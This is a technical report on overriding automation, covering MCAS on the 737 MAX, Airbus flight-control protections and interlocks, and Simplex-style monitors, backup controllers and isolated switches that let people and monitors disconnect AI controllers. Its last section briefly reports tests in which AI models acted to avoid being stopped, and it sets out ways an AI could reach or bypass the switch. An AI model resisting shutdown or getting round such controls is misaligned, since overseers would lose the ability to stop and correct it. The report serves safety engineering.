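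Restoring the power could still have helped. The stabilizer moved at about 0.2 units per second, so holding the thumb switch for 11 seconds would have brought it back to 4.6 units. The crew would then have had five seconds to turn the cutout switches off again. According to Baker and Gates, a passage at the bottom of the runaway-stabilizer checklist suggested that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the forces before cutting the power. That step should have been near the top, because whether the hand wheel would be usable depended on it.

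The Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before that accident, and the crew did not recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer. The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight did use the switches and, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. The hand wheel can thus be an adequate backup in some conditions, but it may fail when the aircraft is faster or further out of trim.

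### How far the crew and the design explain the outcome

The investigators disagree about flight 302. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes EAIB's probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands due to the false sensor reading. BEA objects that all of EAIB's contributing factors also concern MCAS.

BEA gives the crew a larger role in the accident. They did not carry out the stall-recovery or unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when the procedure was to disconnect it. After MCAS activated, they used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust. BEA also faults the airline for sending the new information about MCAS only through a document system that could not show whether pilots had understood it. BEA's one-line summary of the accident lists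 the damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions and the activation of MCAS.

The US position is close to the French one. In comments quoted by Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time, even with MCAS pushing the nose down. The NTSB also called the EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months before the crash. Regulators had required airlines to pass on those instructions, but not to give pilots formal training in them.

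The agencies also disagree about what caused the sensor's false reading. NTSB and BEA attribute it to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the sensor's vane. EAIB's team searched beside the runway and found neither bird remains nor the vane. EAIB thinks the sensor manufacturer's analysis left out possible electrical faults, and it points to earlier electrical problems on the aircraft. The cause matters little for designing an override, because either one would have produced the same false reading, and MCAS had no second reading to check it against.

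BEA's criticisms of the crew fit the flight data. More thumb trim and less thrust would have made the aircraft much easier to control. But some of the crew's omissions are linked to the same faulty sensor. Its false data kept the autothrottle in its take-off setting, with no explicit alert, and the captain's display showed a speed about 20 to 25 knots too low. The aircraft also lacked a warning that its two sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant this warning to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only with an optional indicator that Ethiopian Airlines had not bought.

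The FAA's board found evidence that both crews understood trim poorly, possibly because of how their airlines trained them. It also judged that Boeing had been optimistic in estimating how often crews would mishandle a trim fault.

The cutout was not a good override, even though better flying might well have saved flight 302. The first officer proposed using the cutout switches, and the crew did so within 40 seconds of the automation's first activation. If an override's success depends on what the pilots did in those 40 seconds, it needs either to leave them a stronger control or to limit how much harm the automation can do before the pilots use the override.

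### The redesign

The FAA's board accepted a redesign that mainly imposes such limits. The MAX returned to service after a worldwide grounding that Flightradar24 puts at 20 months. The new software makes four main changes:

- It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, and switches off MCAS and speed trim if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On flight 302 they differed by up to 59. Two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which, so the safe response is to do without the function.
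- It uses the middle value of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and the value it selected last time. With readings of 74.5 and 15.3 and a previous value of 15, it would select 15.3 and ignore the jump.
- It allows only one activation each time the angle of attack is high, and limits the total trim so that the stabilizer cannot overpower the elevators. A pilot can then always hold the nose up with the column.
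- It makes the two flight control computers check each other, because simulator tests had shown that a fault in one computer's processor or memory could also drive the stabilizer nose-down.

Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement warning standard and added notes to the runaway-stabilizer checklist that the hand wheel may be stiff and need two people to turn it. Pilots had to complete a simulator session before flying the MAX again.

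The cutout switches did not change. A crew that uses them on a MAX today still loses the use of the thumb switches, but MCAS should no longer be able to move the stabilizer so far out of position beforehand. This protects against a repeat of flight 302, but less against other faults, such as a motor that runs by itself, where the crew still depends on the hand wheel.

Boeing's figures showed that turning that wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force in normal and operational flight conditions. US rules set no maximum in pounds for a trim wheel, and require only that flying the aircraft not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The board could not test the wheel because the forces in Boeing's engineering simulator were unrealistic, and it accepted a Boeing report, based on flight tests and analysis, that the forces were acceptable. Beringer (2019), in *NextGen Final Report*,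 evaluated how much force people can apply to flight controls, to provide data for updating the rule.

### How to check a cutout

The same check works for any machine with powered actuators. It is best done before the design is fixed, and again on the finished machine.

1. List every source of commands to the actuator, including those that are active only in certain modes, and note which sensors each one uses. MCAS was inactive with the flaps down, so a test in that configuration would have missed it.
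2. Operate each cutout switch in turn, send a command from every source, and record whether the actuator moves. The panel labels are not enough to go on.
3. Look for exceptions. If a new function disables an existing override, as MCAS did with the column cutout, treat that override as missing and decide what replaces it.
4. Write down which controls remain and who has to work them. Count hands as well as controls, since one person may already be busy holding the machine steady.
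5. Find the worst load. Assume that the automation has moved the actuator as far as it can before anyone reacts, and that speed, weight or pressure is at its highest. Measure the force needed and the time it takes to get back to a safe position, on the real machine or on a rig with realistic forces.
6. Switch the automation back on with the original fault still present. Record how soon it acts again and how far it can move the actuator before someone stops it.
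7. If the remaining control is too weak or too slow, move the cut so that the person keeps a powered control, or limit how far the automation can move the actuator. If the person must do something before using the switch, make it a numbered step of the procedure and time an ordinary operator doing it.

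## Overruling an automatic protection or interlock

The 737's cutout switches disconnected a source of commands. That doesn't help when software limits or refuses a person's own commands. The software may be an interlock, like the one a spacecraft builder might add to block an unsafe takeover, or a protection, which automatically limits or reverses commands it classes as dangerous, including a person's. Both prevent accidents when the person is wrong, but a false measurement can make them block the right action. The operator then needs a way to turn off the interlock or protection, and some machines have no switch for that.

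### Fly-by-wire and the three control laws

On older airliners, cables and rods connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces that linkage with computers, which process inputs from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces (Airbus, 2023). On the Airbus A320 family, which includes the A321, the pilot flies with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. Seven computers connect the stick to the surfaces. The two most relevant here are the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

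A control law is the set of rules these computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes three control laws, each giving the computers less power over the pilot than the one before. The table also includes, from a Flight Safety Foundation article, the effect of losing air data units, the computers that process measurements of the surrounding air.

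| Control law | Protections | Automatic trim | A failure that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | Works | None; this is the usual state |
| Alternate | Some | Worked in the 2014 incident below | Loss of two air data units |
| Direct | None | Lost, so pilots trim by hand | Loss of all three air data units |

A mechanical backup sits below these. According to Airways, it is meant only to hold the aircraft's attitude while the crew reset the systems after a total power failure.

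The protection that caused trouble in 2014 guards against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses lift. It uses two limits on this angle, called AlphaProt and AlphaMax. Once the protection is active, the stick's position sets a target angle. Releasing the stick selects AlphaProt, and pulling it fully back selects AlphaMax. AlphaMax is below the stall angle, so a frightened pilot can pull as hard as possible without stalling. Both limits fall as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

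### The Lufthansa A321 of 5 November 2014

The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich at 07:48 in rain, with 109 people aboard and the co-pilot flying. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position and stayed frozen for the next hour and a half. According to Airbus's analysis, reported by the BFU, their value stayed at 4.5 degrees.

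Shortly after 08:03, the captain noticed that the band marking AlphaProt on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, a sensible response to flying too slowly. Here, though, accelerating brought the protection closer to activating, because AlphaProt decreases as the Mach number rises, and the frozen angle-of-attack reading could not decrease as well.

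At 08:03:52 the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. This lowered the angle of attack at which the protection takes over from one degree above AlphaProt to AlphaProt itself, which was then 4.2 degrees. The computers were using an angle of 4.5 degrees, so the protection activated at once and pushed the nose down.

Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three quarters of its travel. The nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose began to rise. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 feet. It had lost about 4,000 feet, and nobody was hurt.

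The captain had to keep holding the stick well back to stay level. The autopilot would not engage and the nose-up trim was limited. The crew checked that their airspeed was right and found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. They reset two other flight control computers, one after the other, but this changed nothing.

At 08:24 the pilots sent a text message to the airline's engineers. Each of the aircraft's air data reference units (ADRs) converts the signal from one sensor into the angle that the flight control computers use. At 08:36, following a suggestion from the ground, the pilots switched off the third ADR, which was connected to the only working sensor. Nothing changed, so they switched it back on.

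The engineers could see this because the aircraft had automatically sent them all three angle readings at 08:11. At 08:52 they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and proposed switching off ADRs 1 and 2. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The captain, who had been holding the stick back for nearly an hour, could stop pulling, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

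### How two wrong sensors prevailed over a correct one

MCAS acted on one sensor, and the usual remedy is to fit more sensors and compare them. The A321 had three, and its ELACs use a voting scheme that averages the three readings and rejects any ADR whose reading differs from the average by more than a threshold.

Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the correct reading is 2 degrees from it and each wrong reading is only 1 degree away. Whenever two sensors stick at the same value, the correct one is twice as far from the average, whatever the true angle, so it reaches the threshold first.

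The ELACs rejected ADR 3 at 08:04:54, about a minute after the nose began to drop. This did not start the descent, because ADR 3's correct reading had no effect on the protection even before it was rejected. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 pass the check, the ELACs calculate with those two and use the third only for comparison.

Voting works well when sensors fail independently, as when a bird breaks one. Water and cold can affect several identical sensors in the same way, and a fourth of the same type might have frozen too. A check for constant values would have had a better chance of detecting the fault. The two frozen values did not change for about seven minutes while the aircraft climbed and accelerated, which is implausible for a working sensor. Airlines gave BFU the results of searches for such constant values in data from past flights. A run-time monitor could make the same search in flight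 and warn the crew, although it would need to avoid false warnings during long periods of smooth cruising.

### How close the crew came to losing the stick

The captain was able to raise the nose by pulling back on the stick because AlphaMax was still higher than the frozen reading. When the autopilot disconnected, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, so full back stick commanded an angle 1.3 degrees higher than the computers were measuring.

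But the aircraft then accelerated from Mach 0.675 to 0.79, and both limits fell. A rough estimate of the remaining margin assumes that the target angle rises in proportion to the stick's movement and that the limits stayed 1.6 degrees apart. The nose is steady when the target equals the frozen 4.5 degrees. BFU gives about two thirds of the stick's backward travel for level flight, which puts AlphaProt near 3.4 degrees and AlphaMax near 5.0. By this estimate, the margin had shrunk from 1.3 degrees to about half a degree.

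Below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick would have commanded a smaller angle than the computers were measuring. The nose would have kept dropping, the aircraft would have gained speed, and the limits would have fallen further. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes this worst case, in which pulling back on the stick cannot stop the descent.

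### Why switching off a data unit worked

The cockpit had no switch for the stall protection, but it had one for each ADR. The protection operates in normal law, which needs more than one usable ADR. The ELACs had already rejected ADR 3, so switching it off had no effect. When the crew later switched off ADR 2 as well, only one ADR was left, and the system changed to alternate law without the protection.

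The same approach can work on other machines. If a function has no off switch, an operator may be able to disable it by removing something it needs, such as a sensor signal, a mode or a power supply, but other functions may need the same thing. Choosing which input to remove also requires detailed knowledge of the system. This crew needed engineers, a data link and 55 minutes, which is more time than an aircraft at 3,000 feet would have had.

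### What the emergency directive told crews to do

Airbus sent a procedure to airlines on 8 December 2014. EASA (2014) made it mandatory the next day, with effect from 11 December, and airlines had to put it in the flight manual and inform every crew before the next flight. The US version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), prints the text. It tells crews to keep one ADR on and turn two off in any of three situations:

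- The speed is above the minimum the crew can select, but the nose keeps going down and pulling the stick back does not stop it. The crew must act immediately.
- In steady, level flight, the AlphaMax strip on the speed display completely covers the AlphaProt strip.
- During a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted, the AlphaProt strip jumps by more than 30 knots.

In the second and third situations, the crew can act before the nose drops. They don't have to work out which sensor is wrong, because turning off any two ADRs takes the aircraft out of normal law. If one ADR was already out of service before departure, the crew turn off just one more in the second and third situations. According to the procedure, the speed display may show the stall-warning range incorrectly as a side effect.

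A similar procedure had existed two years earlier. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) followed an incident in which all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330, a larger Airbus, became blocked during a climb. Investigators suspected the cone-shaped plates under the sensors. EASA therefore required the procedure only for A320-family aircraft with similar plates, and told airlines to remove it from the manual once they had fitted flat ones. But sensors can freeze for other reasons, and the protection reacts the same way regardless. A procedure for overriding a protection should stay in the manual as long as the protection can go wrong, even after airlines have fixed one suspected cause.

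Old procedures left in a manual can also be harmful. The FAA issued a further directive for the A330 and A340 because an earlier one had revised the manual without requiring airlines to delete certain older procedures for this fault (FAA, 2020). The agency was concerned that crews might misapply them and have more work and less control as a result.

EASA's 2015 directive also required airlines to replace certain types of captain's and first officer's sensors with a model less susceptible to bad weather. This makes it less likely that both sensors will freeze, but crews still need the procedure in case they do.

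### The landing interlock at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched, an interlock had blocked two of the aircraft's three means of slowing down.

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reverse thrust directs engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in the air, so the A320's software allowed them only when it had evidence of a landing. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed at least 6,300 kg of load on each main landing gear, or both sets of main wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed that load on both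 main landing gears.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked the aircraft into a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first. The extra speed gave the wings enough lift to keep the aircraft's weight off the left gear. The table uses the report's times, in UTC, and distances from the start of the 2,800-metre runway.

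| Time | Event | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m |
| 15:33:52 | Pilot has selected full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear registers contact; interlock releases | 1,525 m |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully up | 1,680 m |
| 15:34:02 | Reverse thrust at its full setting | 1,900 m |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

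The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which was that the wheels had to be turning fast enough. The brakes started working about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The tyres were probably sliding on the water from the start, which would have kept the wheels from speeding up.

The delay made the accident worse but probably did not cause it by itself. The aircraft slowed at an average of about 1.9 m/s² between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from the moment the pilot selected reverse thrust, it would still have left the runway, at roughly 50 knots instead of 72. The commission accordingly named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed fast and far down the runway, with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10, and could still have abandoned the landing. The commission said the design of the braking systems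 had also affected what the crew did.

The commission found that the crew had no means of overriding the interlock in an emergency. It recommended that Airbus study a way to use the spoilers and reverse thrust regardless of the interlock's logic.

A simple emergency switch would bring back the danger of someone using it in the air. One compromise is a guarded switch that works only when a different kind of measurement also indicates a landing. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero from 15:33:48, apart from one reading of two feet. It could have released the spoilers nine seconds earlier. Altimeters fail as well, so this should be an additional way to satisfy the interlock, alongside the original conditions.

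### What protections prevent, and the A320 lost near Perpignan

Misfires of a protection are easier to count than the stalls it prevents, because most prevented stalls leave no accident report. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits these protections with cutting loss-of-control incidents by 90% compared with the previous generation of airliners. That figure may overstate their effect, since Airbus sells the protections and newer aircraft also have other improvements, such as better instruments and warnings. Still, even a much smaller reduction would outweigh a rare fault that crews can reliably escape.

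Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft follow a different philosophy, which Airways sums up as "command, don't constrain". They discourage a pilot from exceeding a limit but leave the final decision with the pilot. This works better than a firm limit when the sensors are wrong and the pilot is right, but worse when a startled pilot pulls too hard. A firm limit that pilots can quickly override is a reasonable alternative, as long as they know how to override it.

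On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of its lease, killing all seven people aboard. The crew had relied on a protection that wasn't available. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without properly masking the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze during the flight, jamming them at angles of 4.2 and 3.7 degrees.

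The frozen angle-of-attack values were similar to those on the A321 but had the opposite effect. The A321 was flying fast, where the limits are low, so its protection acted when it shouldn't have. The A320's crew was slowing down on purpose to check that the protection worked, but it never triggered because the readings stayed at their cruise values while the real angle of attack rose.

The crew began this check at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual required at least 10,000. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by French investigators, describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the computers to intervene. Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer to its full nose-up position. The stall warning, which used the third sensor, sounded at 99 knots.

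The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data units. It changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim, so the stabilizer stayed where it was. The display showed a message to use manual trim, but according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, neither pilot touched the trim wheel. Full thrust and the trim held the nose up, so pushing the stick fully forward was not enough. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

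The change to direct law did not cause the stall, because the frozen sensors had already removed the protection. But the change took away a function the crew needed for the recovery, when they had little time to read a message.

### The 2025 A320 pitch-down

Some faults happen too quickly for a person to overrule them. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

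BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It says this probably happened while control was switching from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. Airbus traced the problem to ELACs with software version L104. Its statement, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, says solar flares could affect computers running this version. EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update. EASA and the NTSB both treat the ELAC as only a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident, and the NTSB's investigation was still open in January 2026.

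On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The replacement was the earlier version, L103+. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) puts the number of aircraft at around 6,000, more than half the A320 fleet. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) renewed the order in July 2026 and allowed other unaffected versions.

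The crew could probably not have overruled the computer in time. The sidestick sends its commands through the flight control computers, so pulling back would not have bypassed the fault. The A320 does have a switch for each ELAC, but the pilots would have had to notice the movement, suspect an ELAC, choose the right one and reach up to the overhead panel, all within five seconds. People were hurt before the pilots could have done this. In EASA's worst case, the elevator moves violently enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. To prevent that, another computer has to detect the bad command and block it. Crew action can help only if the fault continues or comes back.

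### Designing the exit

Every protection and interlock needs a way for the operator to end it, and the designer should document this along with the measurements the function uses. If the only way is to remove an input, as on the A321, the designer has to test it with each plausible combination of failed sensors. On the A321, switching off one ADR had no effect and switching off another solved the problem, so a procedure that named a single unit could have failed.

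The override procedure should begin with something the operator can see or feel, such as the nose still going down with the stick back, so that the operator recognises when to use it. It should not require the operator to work out that two sensors have frozen at the same angle, a diagnosis that took trained engineers 41 minutes with the readings in front of them.

A person must also be able to use the exit within seconds, measured from the first symptom to when the machine responds to their commands again. At its peak rate of descent, the A321 lost about 670 feet every ten seconds. The designer should compare the measured time with how long the machine can go uncorrected before it does harm. If the person takes longer than that, the exit doesn't count as protection against that fault, and an automatic safeguard has to cover it. If the person is fast enough only when working from memory, they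 must memorize the procedure.

Finally, the procedure needs a short list of what the operator loses, with the first thing to do about each loss. For alternate law on the A320 family, the most important entry is that pulling the stick fully back can stall the aircraft. For direct law, the most important entry is that the trim stays where it is until a pilot moves it by hand. The list should also include when the operator may switch the protection back on. After a sensor fault, the operator can usually do this only on the ground, once someone has identified the faulty reading.

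## Placing an independent switch between an AI controller and the machine

The A320's protections follow fixed rules, so an engineer can work out in advance when they will act. Nobody can do that fully for a learned AI model, because its responses depend on a very large number of values set by training, and testers cannot try every situation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the neural network as untrustworthy by definition. The network may meet objects absent from its training data, an attacker may mislead it with small changes to its input, and its answers may arrive late because the software and chips that run it are designed for average speed rather than a guaranteed maximum delay.

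An override for an AI controller must work without the controller's cooperation. Researchers have found in tests that some AI models act to avoid being stopped, and developers are trying to train models not to. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such training is useful, but the designer of a vehicle or a plant can't count it as the override, because it works only through the controller's own behaviour.

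### The parts between the AI and the actuators

The usual arrangement is called Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to papers from 1998 and 2001, the second of which described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The AI controller has no direct connection to the actuators. Its commands go to a switch, which also receives commands from a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The AI is normally in control, but a run-time monitor sets the switch to the backup when it detects that the machine is heading for danger.

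The backup can be much less capable than the AI. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. For a delivery robot, that might mean only braking in a straight line.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from a US-based standards organisation, turns this arrangement into requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor and the backup use them, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees. Among its other requirements:

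- The switch accepts its setting only from the monitor, and passes on exactly one source of commands at any time.
- The backup's commands are ready at the moment the switch selects them.
- Changing from one source to another does not jolt the machine dangerously.
- The designer measures every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- The system detects and handles failures of its own monitor, switch and backup.

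The standard also allows the AI to operate only in situations where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can recover from it. If a drone's monitor works in any weather but its backup can hold the drone steady only in winds up to 10 m/s, the AI may not fly in stronger winds, even if it copes well with 15 m/s. The designer can raise this limit by building a better backup.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the AI's job would normally demand the strictest level of checking, the monitor, switch and backup must meet that level instead, so certification is still costly. But these parts are simpler than the AI, and the developer can update the AI without repeating most of the work.

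### When the switch must act

The monitor needs to work out whether the backup could still make the machine safe if the AI stayed in control a little longer, and to switch before that is no longer possible. It doesn't need to judge whether the AI's commands are sensible. The rule is therefore only as good as the designer's estimate of what the backup can recover from, a limitation that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also points out. Nesti and colleagues calculated the recoverable states of a motor-driven pendulum mathematically. For a small rover, whose surroundings are harder to describe in equations, they instead set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

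Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a backup that simply brakes. If the car moves at speed *v*, the brakes take effect *t* seconds after the monitor triggers the switch, and they slow the car at *a*, the monitor must trigger at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 4.5 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking. The switch must therefore act at least 27 metres before the obstacle. The table gives the distance for other assumptions.

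| Situation at 15 m/s | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Switch must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s delay | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 27 m |
| 1 s delay | 15 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 1 s delay, AI accelerating at 2 m/s² | 16 m | 28.9 m | 44.9 m |
| 0.3 s delay, slippery road (2.5 m/s²) | 4.5 m | 45 m | 49.5 m |
| 3 s delay, a person as the only backup | 45 m | 22.5 m | 67.5 m |

If the designer underestimates the delay and sets the trigger at 27 metres, a real delay of one second leaves the car only 12 metres for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The estimate has to include the time needed to read the sensors, compute the prediction, move the switch and build up pressure in the brakes. The designer should then add a margin for errors in the measured distance and assume the worst road surface the car may drive on.

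### When the AI gets control back

Suppose a drone's backup controller turns it around at the edge of its permitted area. If the AI regains control as soon as the drone is one metre inside, it may fly the drone straight out again, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Engineers call this chattering, and ASTM asks designers to prevent it. Designers usually make the condition for returning control to the AI stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the switch might return control only after the drone is 50 metres inside the boundary and the AI's proposed commands have been acceptable for several seconds.

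A stricter condition for returning control to the AI doesn't help if the fault is still there. Because its sensor reading was still wrong, MCAS acted again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch. It is sensible to also limit how many times the AI can regain control, and then keep it disconnected until someone has found the cause. The backup must then be able to finish the journey or reach a safe state by itself.

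### When the person and the monitor disagree

ASTM requires the switch to take commands only from the monitor, so a person's disconnect button can't be wired to the switch. The button could signal the monitor instead, but then it would fail whenever the monitor does. It is better to connect the button to a second selector closer to the actuators, like AutoRally's. If that connection is hardwired, the button still works when both the AI and the monitor have crashed. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a light aircraft with a learning autopilot. The pilot is the second backup, after the automatic one, and can either disengage the autopilot or take the control yoke.

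The standard also gives an example of the monitor overriding the person. In a ground-collision avoidance system, of a type the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters, the pilot is the unverified controller. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the flight path is clear. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious, and there is no time to ask, so this falls within the FAA's exception for cases where a user has too little time to decide.

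In most other cases the person should rank higher. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model a team in which the person can take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine gets it back only if both agree. Their model also allows for an operator who intervenes only with probability *p*. If taking over carries a penalty *H*, for effort and risk, an attempt is worthwhile only when human control would save at least *H*/*p*. With a penalty of 2 units, an operator who always intervenes should act once the saving reaches 2, while one who intervenes a quarter of the time should wait until it reaches 8. They tested the method on a simulated drone holding its height and have not yet measured *p* for real operators. Still, the formula shows why a machine with an inattentive operator also needs an automatic monitor.

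Together, these rules let either the person or the monitor disconnect the AI, but reconnecting it requires approval from both.

| Person | Monitor | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the AI | Finds no danger | Keep the AI off until the person reconnects it |
| Leaves the AI on | Predicts danger | Switch to the backup and alert the person |
| Tries to reconnect the AI | Still predicts danger | Keep the AI off and show the reason |
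| Operates by hand | Predicts danger from the person's command | Warn; block the command only if there is no time for a decision |

A monitor that blocks a command, as in the last row, is a protection like the A320's, so it needs the same kind of quick manual override.

### Keeping the AI away from the switch

An independent switch is of little use if the AI controller can change it. The separation needs four rules:

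- The AI's computer does not power the switch, monitor or backup, and cannot turn off their supply. If that computer loses power, the switch selects the backup.
- The AI cannot reconfigure them. It has no access to their programs, limits or updates, which a person changes through separate equipment while the machine is stopped.
- The AI cannot write to the switch's setting. It can only send proposed commands, which the monitor treats as data to check.
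- The AI has no other route to the actuators, such as a maintenance network that bypasses the switch.

The second rule also applies to AI tools used away from the machine. If a plant lets an AI agent maintain its software, that agent's account must not have access to the monitor.

Nesti and colleagues achieved much of this separation on a single chip. A small program called a hypervisor divides the chip's processors, memory and devices between two isolated systems. The first runs the neural network under Linux, while the second handles sensing and actuator commands and runs the monitor and the backup, so a crash or an intrusion on the AI's side should not reach them. The second system also switches to the backup if the AI's output is late. In experiments on the pendulum and the rover, the backup prevented failures that the AI would have caused.

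The design uses one chip because separate computers take up more space, weigh more and use more power. However, a fault in the chip or its power supply can stop both sides at once. On a machine that carries people, the person's own control should therefore be outside that chip.

### Argus: a monitor for three AI drivers

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor and a rule-based backup driver on three AI driving systems in a simulator. Each system turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path. The monitor projects the motion of the car and everything around it three seconds ahead and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling in a dangerous place. If four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop, the backup driver takes over and steers around the obstacle or brakes. The AI gets control back after 20 checks in a row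 without a hazard.

The researchers ran each system with and without Argus on 240 routes, repeating the experiments five times. Argus prevented 64.38% of violations on average. This average gives equal weight to the three kinds of violation and to two sets of routes. Stalling, the easiest kind to prevent, raises it. On the 220 shorter routes, collisions fell by 51%, from about ten per kilometre to about five. The cars completed 33–40% of those routes without any violation, up from 14–17%. No system completed any of the 20 long routes free of violations, with or without Argus.

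The AI drivers were poor, so the results indicate how much a monitor can improve a weak AI but reveal little about a good one. Wang and colleagues also prove that Argus keeps the car safe, assuming that the monitor perceives its surroundings accurately and that the model of the car's motion is right. The rate of five collisions per kilometre reflects how far the tests fell short of those assumptions.

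A takeover occurred in the three seconds before about 94% of violations, but roughly 36% of all takeovers were unnecessary. A small trial with one of the AI drivers on ten routes illustrates how the trigger setting affects this balance.

| Hazard warnings needed for a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Routes completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
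| 1 of the last 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 of the last 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of the last 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of the last 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

When the monitor waited for more warnings before taking over, it missed hazards and its takeovers were no more accurate. Acting on a single warning let it catch every hazard, but it interrupted the AI so often that the car completed fewer routes.

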